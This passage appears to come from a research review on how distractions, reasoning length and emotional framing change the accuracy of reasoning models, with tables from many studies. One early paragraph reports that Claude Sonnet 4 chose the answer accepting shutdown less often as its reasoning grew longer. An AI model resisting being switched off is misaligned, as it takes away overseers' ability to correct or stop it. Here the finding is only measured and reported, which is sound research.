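A sensible person might expect sleep and stress to affect grades, so they are not distractions in the same sense as a riddle about fruit. The model had a plausible but wrong idea of what was relevant, and longer reasoning strengthened it. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, longer reasoning stopped making most models' predictions worse. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning even without these examples.

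Longer reasoning can also change what a model expresses when the prompt contains no distraction. On questions about whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer 60% of the time with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. Its longer traces contained more emotional language and self-reflection. In contrast, o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's barely changed.

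### Setting the length or ranking by length

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways, which support different conclusions. In the first, they set a budget. For the Claude and open-weight models, the system prompt specified a number of thinking tokens and included the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They ran every question at every budget and averaged over all replies with the same budget, so a confused reply stayed in its group however long it became.

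In the other design, they did not mention length. They sampled five replies to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy of all the shortest replies, all the second-shortest, and so on. Sorting within each question controls for difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write more on harder problems, so comparing long traces with short ones across questions would partly compare hard questions with easy ones.

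But sorting cannot remove differences between attempts at the same question. Confusion in one attempt may make a model both write more and get the answer wrong, in which case cutting the trace short would not have helped.

Confusion alone can make accuracy fall steeply as reasoning gets longer, even if the extra length does no harm. Suppose a model gets confused in 20% of its attempts, that confused attempts are always wrong and longer than the others, and that the rest are always right. The shortest of five attempts is wrong only if all five are confused, which happens 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of the time. The longest is right only if none of them is confused, which happens 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Accuracy would therefore fall from almost 100% for the shortest attempt to 33% for the longest.

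Other work suggests that confusion does lengthen traces. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that wrong traces were significantly longer than right ones, and that much of the extra length went into revisiting unstable or incorrect hypotheses. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that traces stay short when the model starts well and grow long when it struggles to recover from flawed reasoning. It also describes a model first having the right answer, then abandoning it and following a longer wrong path.

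However, ranking attempts by length does not automatically produce a decline in accuracy. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 attempts at each question and split them at the median length. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, although its errors varied more from one attempt to the next. Those prompts had no added distractions, and distractions may make confused attempts more common.

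The table compares the two designs on the counting questions with mathematical distractions and on 200 logic puzzles, in which the model must use many clues to work out who sits where. Most of the puzzles include irrelevant clues.

| Models | Counting, larger budget | Counting, longer samples | Puzzles, larger budget | Puzzles, longer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Falls | Falls | Rises overall | Falls |
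| o3-mini | Stays near 100% | Stays near 100% | Rises | Falls |
| o3 | Stays near 100% | Falls slightly at most | No clear trend | Falls |
| o4-mini | Stays near 100% | Falls slightly with several distractions | No clear trend | Falls |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls | No clear trend | Falls |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Falls sharply | No clear trend | Falls |

On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest samples and 30% for its longest, but it did not fall like this with set reasoning budgets. Confusion therefore probably explains much of the 40-point difference. The models followed the budgets only loosely, though, so asking R1 for more reasoning may not have changed its traces enough to show an effect. The puzzle results were similar, in that all nine models did worse in their longer samples, yet larger budgets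 improved the accuracy of four of them.

The best evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm comes from the Claude models, which lost accuracy on the counting questions under both designs. But the instruction to use every token might have suggested that the questions were harder than they looked. When Gema and colleagues told the models that they did not need to use the whole budget, all three Claude models still lost accuracy with mathematical distractions. With Python snippets, Opus 4 lost less accuracy than before and Sonnet 3.7 stayed stable, so the instruction seems to explain part of the effect.

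An experimenter can also control the length of reasoning without telling the model. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop too early and ended the trace when it reached the token budget. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 competition problems without added distractions. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop is about half a problem, so accuracy was practically flat between the last two budgets.

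Zhou and colleagues also read 80 cases in which a right answer turned into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one, it had correctly counted 220 combinations, then wrote that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. Models can therefore abandon a right answer during longer reasoning even without a distraction. Running the same test on the counting questions would show whether distractions turn the flat part of the curve into a decline. However, the added "Wait" may itself lead a model to reconsider a right answer.

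### Where longer reasoning did no harm

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC or on three standard arithmetic tests. The amount of reasoning could still matter, because the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on all four tests, less than they wrote on the counting questions with mathematical distractions. The distractions in GSM-IC are also simple facts, while those in the counting questions look like parts of a harder problem.

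The type of distraction mattered even when the counting question stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the mathematical statements with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behaviour of language models, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at all budgets, with a largest drop of about 2 points.

Without distractions, models should answer a question as easy as counting to two correctly at almost any reasoning length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares longer and shorter attempts at the same questions. On easy questions, accuracy was high at almost every length and dropped only slightly in the longest traces. On questions that the model could solve only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and was lower for traces outside that range. The mathematical distractions may have turned an easy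 question into one that the models could solve only some of the time.

*Lost in the Noise* is the closest later test of the counting result, and it covers question answering, reasoning and tool use. It too ranks samples by length, and with distractions in the prompt, accuracy fell as the traces grew longer on every benchmark in that analysis. The models also attended disproportionately to the words of the distraction, especially when they answered wrongly. Topic drift would produce this attention pattern, but a confused model might show it too. The models in these tests, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025, so the results are little evidence of how far the models of late 2026 drift.

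### Distractions that compete with the question

The difference between mathematical and philosophical distractions suggests that only some irrelevant text competes with the question. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) studied this with a benchmark called CogLoadBench. Each prompt contains several small problems, then repeats the one question the model should answer. The other problems are the distractions. Five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters gave a brief explanation before each answer. The researchers did not vary the length of the reasoning, so the benchmark tests which kinds of distraction do damage, but not whether the damage grows as the reasoning gets longer.

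The target word problem might be about Julia's scones. A dissimilar distraction is about Gavin's catches in a sports game, and a similar one is about Julia's cookies, with different operations. The benchmark also includes analogies, in which the model infers a rule from examples, and chains of steps, in which one thing turns into another. The table shows the five models' average accuracy with the same number of distractions of each kind.

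| Task | Dissimilar distractions (%) | Similar distractions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 87.8 | 79.7 | −8.1 |
| Analogies | 52.3 | 21.0 | −31.3 |
| Chains of steps | 93.8 | 97.8 | +4.0 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference between the tasks. In the word problems and analogies, a similar distraction can lead the model to apply a different operation or rule to the target. In the chains, the question is where a named item, such as an invented sediment, came from. The name identifies the right chain, so it hardly matters how similar the other chains are.

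Much of the 31-point drop on analogies may have a simpler cause, which is that the question was ambiguous. In one problem, the code for Nevada is "ho" and the code for Las Vegas is "!ho", so the rule is to add an exclamation mark at the start. Similar distractions also pair places with codes but follow another rule, such as adding a hash sign at the end. The published prompt does not seem to specify which examples belong to the final question. Each prompt in this comparison had five sets of examples, only one of which followed the right rule. A model that picked a set at random and followed its rule would be right 20% of the time, close to the 21.0% the models achieved. The word problems are a fairer test, and the effect on them ranged from 1.5 points for Qwen3-14B to 15.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

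Distractions also do more harm when they are hard to separate from the relevant text. When the researchers shuffled the lines within each word problem, average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.3%. When they mixed the lines of all the problems together, it fell to 55.1%, although every line was still labelled with its problem. The statements were the same in all three conditions.

In the Bangla arithmetic problems that Al Nazi and colleagues used, the most harmful distractions were quantities that belonged to someone other than the person in the question. Models got between 46% and 94% of problems with these distractions wrong, compared with 27% to 86% for events that had no effect and 24% to 81% for irrelevant properties. The ranges overlap widely, but their order is consistent with the idea that distractions do most harm when a model could easily use them in the calculation.

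Competition also explains much of the counting experiment's results. The mathematical statements are about the same games or fruits as the question, and the word "calculate" encourages a model to use the numbers in them. Remarks about philosophy suggest no calculation. It is harder to explain why one of the other distractions was harmless, because it directly offered the model a wrong answer by stating that 90% of models agree with the user's preference for a total of 4.

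## How irrelevant context shortens reasoning and reduces checking

In the drift experiments, models kept returning to the distraction and wrote more. Irrelevant text can also shorten reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) describes how a model may immediately recognize that the text is irrelevant, set it aside, and then reason less than it would have without the text.

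### One problem in four settings

Rodionov and colleagues gave reasoning models the same problem in four ways: alone, with a second, independent problem that the model also had to solve, after a 64,000-token extract from Shakespeare's plays labeled "old data", or after an unrelated exchange with a user. They chose Shakespeare because the text is clearly irrelevant and gives a model no reason to try to use it.

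Their main test was IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems with short answers. The models could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning in every condition and rarely reached that limit, so it does not explain the results. The table shows results for three of the models: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and recent models from Alibaba and Google.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Tokens | Accuracy, after Shakespeare (%) | Tokens | Cost (points) |
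|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 24,180 | 64.0 | 11,876 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 28,771 | 67.8 | 16,415 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 9,240 | 67.0 | 6,252 | 5.7 |

If the extract flipped 15% of the answers, each drop in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so any of the drops is unlikely to be due to chance.

The extract's length may matter more than its irrelevance. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% with 11,055 tokens and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% with 15,465, almost the same as with Shakespeare. The researchers had not picked the lemmas to help with the particular problems, but the lemmas were still about mathematics.

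Shorter reasoning reduced accuracy much less on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, where baseline accuracy was higher. With a long extract, gpt-oss-120b wrote 33% less and its accuracy fell from 89% to 88%, while Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24% less and fell from 87% to 85%. The unrelated exchange affected Qwen more, shortening its traces by 73% and lowering its accuracy to 81%.

### Thinking on and off

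Rodionov and colleagues also compared a Qwen model's two modes and found that irrelevant context shortened its output by 53% with thinking on and by 19% with thinking off. These figures measure length, not accuracy, and a long trace contains more that the model can leave out. Lei and colleagues found that replies with thinking off still contain written reasoning, so they are not purely direct answers.

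A model forced to answer directly does no checking that irrelevant context could reduce. If irrelevant context lowers accuracy by reducing checking, it should therefore harm forced direct answers less than written reasoning, as long as it does not also disrupt how the model reads the question.

Rodionov and colleagues concluded that the shortening may emerge early in the training that teaches a model to reason at length. They tested Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from intermediate stages of training. A 7-billion-parameter version that had completed only the first stage of this reasoning training already showed the effect. With no added context, it scored 94.5% on MATH-500 problems, using 2,671 tokens of reasoning. After 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it scored 91.4% with 1,908 tokens, and after unrelated exchanges of the same total length, it scored 89.1% with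 1,611.

In other instruction-tuned models, irrelevant context can lower accuracy even when there is no reasoning trace to shorten. In a side experiment on MMLU, Zhang and colleagues put about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text before each question, made the models answer directly, and measured the probability they gave the correct letter. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell 4.5 points from 73.8%, while Gemma 4 12B's fell 0.1 points from 78.5%. The base version of the Qwen model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, lost only 1.0 point.

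### What the models leave out

To see which part of the reasoning disappears, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in each trace, which is the first possible final answer the model states. The text after it is mostly checking, doubting or trying another method. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages on MATH-500.

| Model | First candidate, problem alone (token) | First candidate, after Shakespeare (token) | Whole trace, problem alone | Whole trace, after Shakespeare | Shortening that falls after the first candidate (%) |
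|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 3,421 | 2,375 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,689 | 2,545 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,929 | 1,227 | 97 |

With the extract, the models took nearly as long to reach a first answer as they did without it, but they stopped much sooner afterward. Qwen3-32B was significantly more likely to end its thinking directly after stating a final answer.

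How much this matters depends on what the checking achieves. Let c be the accuracy of the first candidate answers, g the share of wrong candidates that checking repairs, and h the share of right candidates that it spoils. If the model does a fraction s of its usual checking, and the benefits and harms both shrink in proportion, then

final accuracy = c + s × [(1 − c) × g − c × h].

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's first answer is right on 60% of hard problems (c), and full checking fixes 40% of its wrong answers (g) but spoils 3% of its right ones (h). Full checking raises accuracy to 74.2%, while half the checking raises it to 67.1%. On easy problems with c = 95%, g = 40% and h = 2%, the repairs and the damage almost cancel, so halving the checking changes accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The same reduction in checking could therefore lower accuracy by about 7 points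 on olympiad problems and barely change it on easier ones.

Other studies also suggest that much checking is unnecessary. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), the long tails of traces by QwQ-32B and a Qwen3 thinking model are mostly verification and rephrasing that neither advance the solution nor introduce errors. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that a fair number of traces move from a correct intermediate answer to a wrong one, so h is not zero.

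### Rewriting the end of a trace

Adding irrelevant Shakespeare text to the prompt changes the model's reasoning trace in many ways, any of which could make the model stop early. To hold the trace fixed, Rodionov and colleagues removed the ends of nearly finished traces and had the model rewrite the endings with or without the irrelevant context in the prompt. With the long context, 46% of the traces finished, compared with 21% without it.

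In one of these traces, the model had found that 196 has nine divisors and confirmed it a second way. With nothing added to the prompt, it proposed checking once more. With 128 tokens of irrelevant text, it also looked for another way to check. With 16,000 tokens, it gave the answer without checking again.

The effect was much weaker in two other models. For traces written without any added context, the share of cases in which the model finished rose from 12.2% without the Shakespeare extract to 14.8% with it for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 35.0% to 35.5% for Gemma 4 31B. Yet the extract had shortened both models' complete traces by more than a third, so it may have made them stop at earlier points that this test did not examine. Unrelated exchanges had a clearer effect on the same traces, raising the rates to 18.8% for Qwen and 56.8% for Gemma.

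The researchers also measured Qwen3-32B's confidence by interrupting its reasoning traces with a sentence, written in the model's own voice, saying it would rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so they counted how often it chose the highest.

| Where the trace came from | Problem alone (%) | After 128 irrelevant tokens (%) | After 16,000 irrelevant tokens (%) | After an unrelated exchange (%) |
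|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2 | 48.2 | 85.4 | 64.4 |

The reasoning within each row is identical, so the extra confidence is unwarranted. Fewer checks in the second row's traces would explain their lower ratings. Confidence also rose when the model rated only the first half of a trace, from 38.0% to 57.8% with 16,000 tokens. The increase was smaller on a numerical scale, from 85.9% to 90.4%, partly because the model already gave its top score often.

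Excess confidence could explain why the model checks its work less. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that models trained to state their confidence wrote more and checked their work more when that confidence was low. But that pattern came from the training, and in Rodionov's experiment the long context might raise confidence and reduce checking without one causing the other.

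### Restoring the checks

If missing checks cause the loss of accuracy, adding them back should reverse it. Rodionov and colleagues tested this on the olympiad problems. They took the reasoning that models had written with the Shakespeare extract in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end, and had the models continue. They ran one version with the extract still in the prompt and another with it removed.

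| Model | Problem alone (%) | After Shakespeare (%) | Extra check, extract kept (%) | Extra check, extract removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Gemma recovered most of its lost accuracy only when the extract was removed. It also checked for longer without the extract, writing 10,301 tokens in total instead of 8,058. The extract therefore seems to make checking less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen's results are less clear. If removing the extract changed 5% of the outcomes, the difference between the last two columns would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so Gemma's 3.5-point difference would be significant and Qwen's 0.8-point difference would not. Even without the extract, Qwen stayed 5 points below its normal accuracy. Some of its traces may have contained errors that a final check could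 not correct.

Asking for more effort in advance did not reliably help. When a prompt demanded absolute maximum effort and told the model to test its logic against every alternative, Qwen's loss from distraction fell from 6.7 to 3.9 points and Gemma's from 5.7 to 2.9, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 9.8 to 12.1. The prompt made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more both with and without the extract, so the extract still halved the length of its reasoning. Qwen improved even though its reasoning traces after the extract became slightly shorter. These changes are small enough that chance could explain any one of them.

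As a last remedy, Rodionov and colleagues further trained the early reasoning version of Olmo 3 on a tenth of its original examples, most of them now preceded by Shakespeare or unrelated exchanges of up to 16,000 tokens. They then tested it on MATH-500 problems.

| Added context | Accuracy before (%) | Tokens before | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 2,671 | 96.1 | 2,869 |
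| Unrelated exchanges, 16,000 tokens | 92.2 | 1,781 | 94.5 | 2,674 |
| Unrelated exchanges, 32,000 tokens | 89.1 | 1,611 | 89.8 | 2,606 |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4 | 1,908 | 93.8 | 2,806 |

The training nearly restored the traces to their usual length, even with twice as much added text as the model had seen in training. But distraction still lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 3.6 before the training. This evidence is thin because the percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 128. A single problem is therefore worth 0.8 points, and a real improvement of 2 or 3 points could have gone unnoticed.

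In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the short reasoning traces they had written for prompts containing several questions, keeping only traces with right answers. The models then answered single questions with nothing added. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 49% fewer tokens on average over five mathematics benchmarks and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 34% fewer and lost no accuracy. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model's reasoning shrank by 38% before the first correct answer and by 72% after it, so here too the checking shrank most.

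Shorter traces with less checking are therefore not always less accurate. Deng and colleagues may have avoided a loss because they trained only on successful traces, which could teach a model to drop only the useless checks. However, Qwen lost 2.4 points on the hardest of the five benchmarks, a set of competition problems from 2025. Still, the two training experiments make it doubtful that shorter reasoning explains all of the accuracy lost when irrelevant context is added. The context probably also makes the remaining reasoning worse.

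### A second question to answer

Two of Rodionov's conditions may shorten reasoning for reasons mostly unrelated to distraction. In one, the prompt contained a second problem, which was part of the task and so not a distraction. Accuracy fell further in this condition than it did with Shakespeare text. Qwen3.5-27B solved 66.8% of the problems that came first and 58.0% of those that came second. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82.8% to 68.3% on first problems and 65.8% on second problems.

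Deng and colleagues had already reported the same shortening in February 2026, and their controls help to explain it. Adding the question "1+1=?" after a mathematics problem shortened the reasoning about the problem by 43% in the DeepSeek model and 49% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A difficult second question had about the same effect. Adding a plain statement instead shortened the reasoning by only 15% and 9%, so the effect seems to come mostly from having a second question to answer rather than from the extra text.

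The loss of accuracy with two questions probably has causes besides shorter reasoning. With two grade-school problems in a prompt, the DeepSeek model used 471 tokens per problem and got 55.8% right. After the training on short traces, it used 547 tokens on a single problem and got 91.2% right. This small difference in length can hardly explain a 35-point gap in accuracy. *REST* (2025), which tested reasoning models on several problems at once, found that they sometimes left out a question or made mistakes summarising their answers. Similar errors may have occurred when gpt-oss-120b solved only 51% of the first programming tasks in Rodionov's pairs but 86% of the second.

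A model may reason less after an unrelated exchange because it is imitating the style of the conversation so far. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, interrupted open-weight models in the middle of tasks that required tools and had another model rewrite their earlier reasoning as compact notes. The models then continued from either the original reasoning or the notes. They wrote less after the notes in 151 of 172 comparisons, with typical reductions between 20% and 50% depending on the model. They completed 166 of 174 tasks from the notes, compared with 165 from the original reasoning. Paraphrases of about the original length did not shorten the later reasoning.

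A model could also imitate a short, confident reply from earlier in a chat. In the rewriting experiment, Qwen3.5-27B finished 18.8% of the traces after one unrelated exchange and 28.8% after four. Imitation would predict this increase, but the longer history also added more text. Imitation cannot explain the effect of text from Shakespeare's plays, because they contain no worked solutions to copy.

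### Do other models shorten their reasoning?

In an independent test, Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of irrelevant pseudo-words before MMLU-Pro questions. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote 20% fewer tokens (1,631 instead of 2,041), and its score fell by only 0.4 points. The same model had written half as much reasoning and lost almost 10 points on Rodionov's olympiad problems, which are harder and had more text before them.

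OpenAI's stronger models did not clearly shorten their reasoning. At the high setting, GPT-5.4's reasoning went from 486 to 536 tokens and GPT-5.5's from 522 to 516, while their scores fell by 0.3 and 0.5 points. Newer training may have fixed the problem, or their reasoning on such questions may already be too short to shrink much. A test on olympiad problems would distinguish these explanations.

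A model might also cut its reasoning short because it predicts that it will run out of space. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues call this "context anxiety" in *Lost in Context* (2026). They gave six models versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, and counted how often a model gave up on the grounds that the solution would exceed its limits. Every puzzle fitted within the limits, yet such cases accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

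The effects of the long Shakespeare extract don't closely resemble context anxiety. Models with context anxiety express doubt about whether they can finish, but the extract made Qwen3-32B more confident. Anxious models also used 54% more tokens when they solved a puzzle, while the models Rodionov tested used fewer.

### Harm without a mention

Derailment and topic drift both require the distraction to enter the trace. In Rodionov's experiment, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B both wrote much less even though they correctly dismissed the distraction. Qwen3-32B referred to Shakespeare in only a handful of its MATH-500 traces. In one, it wrote in the middle of a geometry problem that Coriolanus becomes consul and goes into exile, added that this was unrelated, and returned to the geometry. Qwen3.5-27B usually began by describing the structure of the prompt and stating that the old data did not matter.

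A distraction may have affected a trace even if the trace never mentions it, or mentions it only to reject it. Deleting every mention would not restore the missing checks. Even a small change can alter the length of a trace. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that when only the first token of a partly written trace was replaced and the rest was kept, the model went on to write significantly more or less, depending on the token.

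The shorter traces after Shakespeare seem to contradict *Lost in the Noise*, in which distractions made traces longer while accuracy fell. The likely explanation is that traces grow longer when the added text gives the model something to try, as the percentages in the counting questions did. Shakespeare gives it nothing to calculate with, and neither do lemmas about other problems, even though they are also mathematics. The amount of text differed as well, from a few sentences in the counting questions to 64,000 tokens here. Varying the amount of text and its similarity to the question separately, on the same problems, would show which one determines whether a model reasons too much or too little.

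## Threats, emotional wording and the rumination hypothesis

Unlike a passage of Shakespeare, threats and emotional wording concern the user, the model or the consequences of the answer, so they may be harder to ignore. According to the rumination hypothesis, a model that reasons in writing keeps returning to a threat, a failure or an emotional theme and neglects the task. A model forced to answer directly writes no reasoning in which this could happen, so rumination could explain why threats lowered accuracy in Roger's experiment only when the models wrote out their reasoning.

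The rumination hypothesis holds only if emotional wording lowers accuracy, lowers it more when the model reasons in writing than when it answers directly, and causes the errors by leading the model to return to the emotional theme. The hypothesis doesn't require models to feel anything, and words such as "panic" and "frustration" describe the text they write.

### Problems rewritten in six emotions

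Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, trained a small model to rewrite problems in a tone of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise while keeping every quantity. They produced 5,400 emotional versions from 400 GSM8K problems, 300 easier arithmetic problems from MultiArith, and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. One problem asks how far Elvis is from his house after he drives at 18 miles per hour, west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours. The disgust version calls the hours "disgusting" and "revolting" and has Elvis crawling along in a filthy state. Qwen-2.5-3B correctly answered 54 miles to the original but gave 234, the total distance he drove, for the disgust version.

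The researchers tested eighteen models and reported accuracy losses of 2 to 10 points. Without a reasoning prompt, disgust lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 points, fear by 5.2, sadness by 4.1, anger by 2.6, surprise by 2.4 and joy by 1.9. Larger models generally lost less. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, lost 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on ARC-Challenge.

Rewording alone did little harm. When the researchers padded the problems to a similar length with neutral words, accuracy changed by about 1 point on average, in no consistent direction. They also tried three other styles on two small models. Archaic and bureaucratic English caused no loss, although another AI model rated the bureaucratic problems as the least natural of all. Adding details of decay and grime in a flat tone, with no emotion words, lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, roughly as much as emotional rewriting did.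 Vivid, unpleasant content may therefore cause the harm, whether or not anyone in the problem expresses an emotion.

### Changed tone or changed meaning

Rewriting a problem can also make it harder by changing its meaning. To test this, Dokme and colleagues had their rewriting model turn each emotional version back into neutral language without seeing the original. If the tone caused the whole loss, accuracy should have returned to its original level. The table shows the results on GSM8K without a reasoning prompt. The last column is calculated from the other three.

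| Models | Original (%) | Emotional (%) | Neutralised (%) | Share of the loss that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve open models, average | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 24 |
| Six frontier models, average | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 100 |

Neutral language restored most of the lost accuracy in the open models, but about two thirds of the loss remained in the frontier models, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing. A likely reason is that the emotional rewriting had changed the meaning of some problems, and the neutral versions kept the change.

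Two of the paper's examples suggest this. In the original version of one, children stand 8 in a row, with 7 rows for each of 5 schools, so there are 280 children. The fear version has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". Llama-3.1-8B answered 56, which follows from a natural reading of the new sentence. In the other example, Emily scores 16 points and then 33 points in a game. The sad version describes "a brief surge to 33 points in the second", which could mean her total rose to 33.

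The researchers checked whether rewriting a problem had changed its meaning. Software confirmed that numbers and words like "each" and "half" were still there, an AI model compared the meanings, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. An audit of 2,400 GSM8K rewrites found only three errors, all borderline. But when several versions of a problem passed the checks, the researchers kept the one least similar to the original, which makes a subtle shift in meaning more likely.

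Changes in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the archaic and bureaucratic versions went through the same checks and caused no loss. But they could explain much of the 1 to 2 points that the best models lost.

### Emotional sentences around an unchanged problem

Threatening or praising a model usually leaves the problem unchanged. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues tested such framing in 28,000 trials with five frontier models from 2026 and four reasoning benchmarks. They compared positive, negative and neutral prompts on the same questions, with three levels of emotional intensity. They hypothesized in advance that threats would lower accuracy if models behaved like people under stress, and that praise would lower it if models were prone to flattery.

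Accuracy differed by 0.04 points between positive and negative framings (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.42). With both framings, it was 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral accuracy of 88.9%. The p-value for this drop was about 0.02, but it rose to about 0.06 after a correction for testing several hypotheses, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The study therefore leaves open whether emotional framing lowers accuracy slightly or not at all. It gives much stronger evidence that threats are no worse than praise. This fits poorly with the rumination hypothesis, because a threat gives a model more to dwell on than a compliment does. Joshi and colleagues later added a distraction without emotional content, and the results supported the simpler explanation that any irrelevant text slightly lowers accuracy.

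Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, also left the problems unchanged but put one emotional sentence in the user's voice before each question. They tested three open-weight models on six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, especially on GSM8K and medical questions. Results varied more on questions about social situations, where an emotional sentence could plausibly affect the interpretation. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid", made only a modest difference, and human-written sentences had much the same effect as AI-written ones.

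The researchers then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. This raised accuracy more reliably than using the same emotion for every question. The same emotional wording may therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, as Zhang and colleagues found with meaningless text.

### Why rewriting does more harm than framing

These results are closer to those of Dokme and colleagues than they first appear. The six frontier models Dokme and colleagues tested lost an average of 1.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the problems and the prompt, close to the 1.3 to 1.4 points that Joshi and colleagues measured. The large losses came from smaller models, which Joshi and colleagues did not test.

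The position of the emotional words also matters. Llama-3.3-70B was tested in both of the other experiments, so a difference between models cannot explain the difference in its results. On GSM8K, adding an emotional sentence before the question hardly changed its accuracy, while rewriting the problem in emotional language lowered it by 3.1 points without a reasoning prompt and by 4.3 with one. A model can skip an added sentence, but in a rewritten problem it has to separate the emotional words from the numbers next to them.

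The emotion also has a different target. In one rewritten problem, a farmer called John is trapped in a suffocating pineapple field. The danger is to John, and the model faces no consequences for a wrong answer. The threats in Roger's experiment were aimed at the model and left the question unchanged, so the losses from the rewritten problems are weak evidence about threats of that kind.

### Losses with and without a reasoning prompt

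Dokme and colleagues ran every problem with a plain prompt and again with a prompt to think step by step. The table shows the average losses from emotional rewriting and the resulting asymmetry.

| Models | Problems | Loss, plain prompt (points) | Loss, step by step (points) | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve open models | GSM8K | 5.1 | 4.2 | −0.9 |
| Twelve open models | MultiArith | 2.9 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
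| Twelve open models | ARC-Challenge | 6.2 | 4.2 | −2.0 |
| Six frontier models | GSM8K | 2.3 | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| Six frontier models | MultiArith | 1.1 | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Six frontier models | ARC-Challenge | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

The open models lost less when they reasoned step by step, the opposite of what the rumination hypothesis predicts. For the arithmetic problems, though, the plain prompt only told the model to answer and to put the final number after a marker. It didn't request or force a direct answer, and most models evidently wrote out their working. Llama-3.3-70B got 96.8% on GSM8K with the plain prompt, but when Qu and Gomes told the same model not to show any reasoning on similar problems, it got 24.1%. So the arithmetic comparison is mostly between two kinds of written reasoning.

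Two models may have answered directly more often. On MultiArith, Qwen-2.5-7B got 68.3% with the plain prompt and 99.0% step by step, and Mistral-7B got 52.0% and 81.3%. Whether these models show the asymmetry depends on the baseline. Compared with the original problems, emotional wording raised their accuracy by 0.5 and 1.5 points with the plain prompt and lowered it by 2.1 and 0.7 points step by step. Compared with the neutralised versions, it lowered accuracy by 4.8 and 7.8 points with the plain prompt and by only 1.8 and 2.9 points step by step. With the plain prompt, both models did better on the neutralised problems than on the originals, perhaps because the new wording led them to write more.

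The science questions are a better test. Their plain prompt told the models to reply with only the answer's letter and not to explain. Lei and colleagues found that models given such instructions rarely reason on multiple-choice questions, so most of these replies were probably direct answers. The floor effect is also small, because the open models averaged 82.5% when they gave only a letter and 85.5% when they reasoned.

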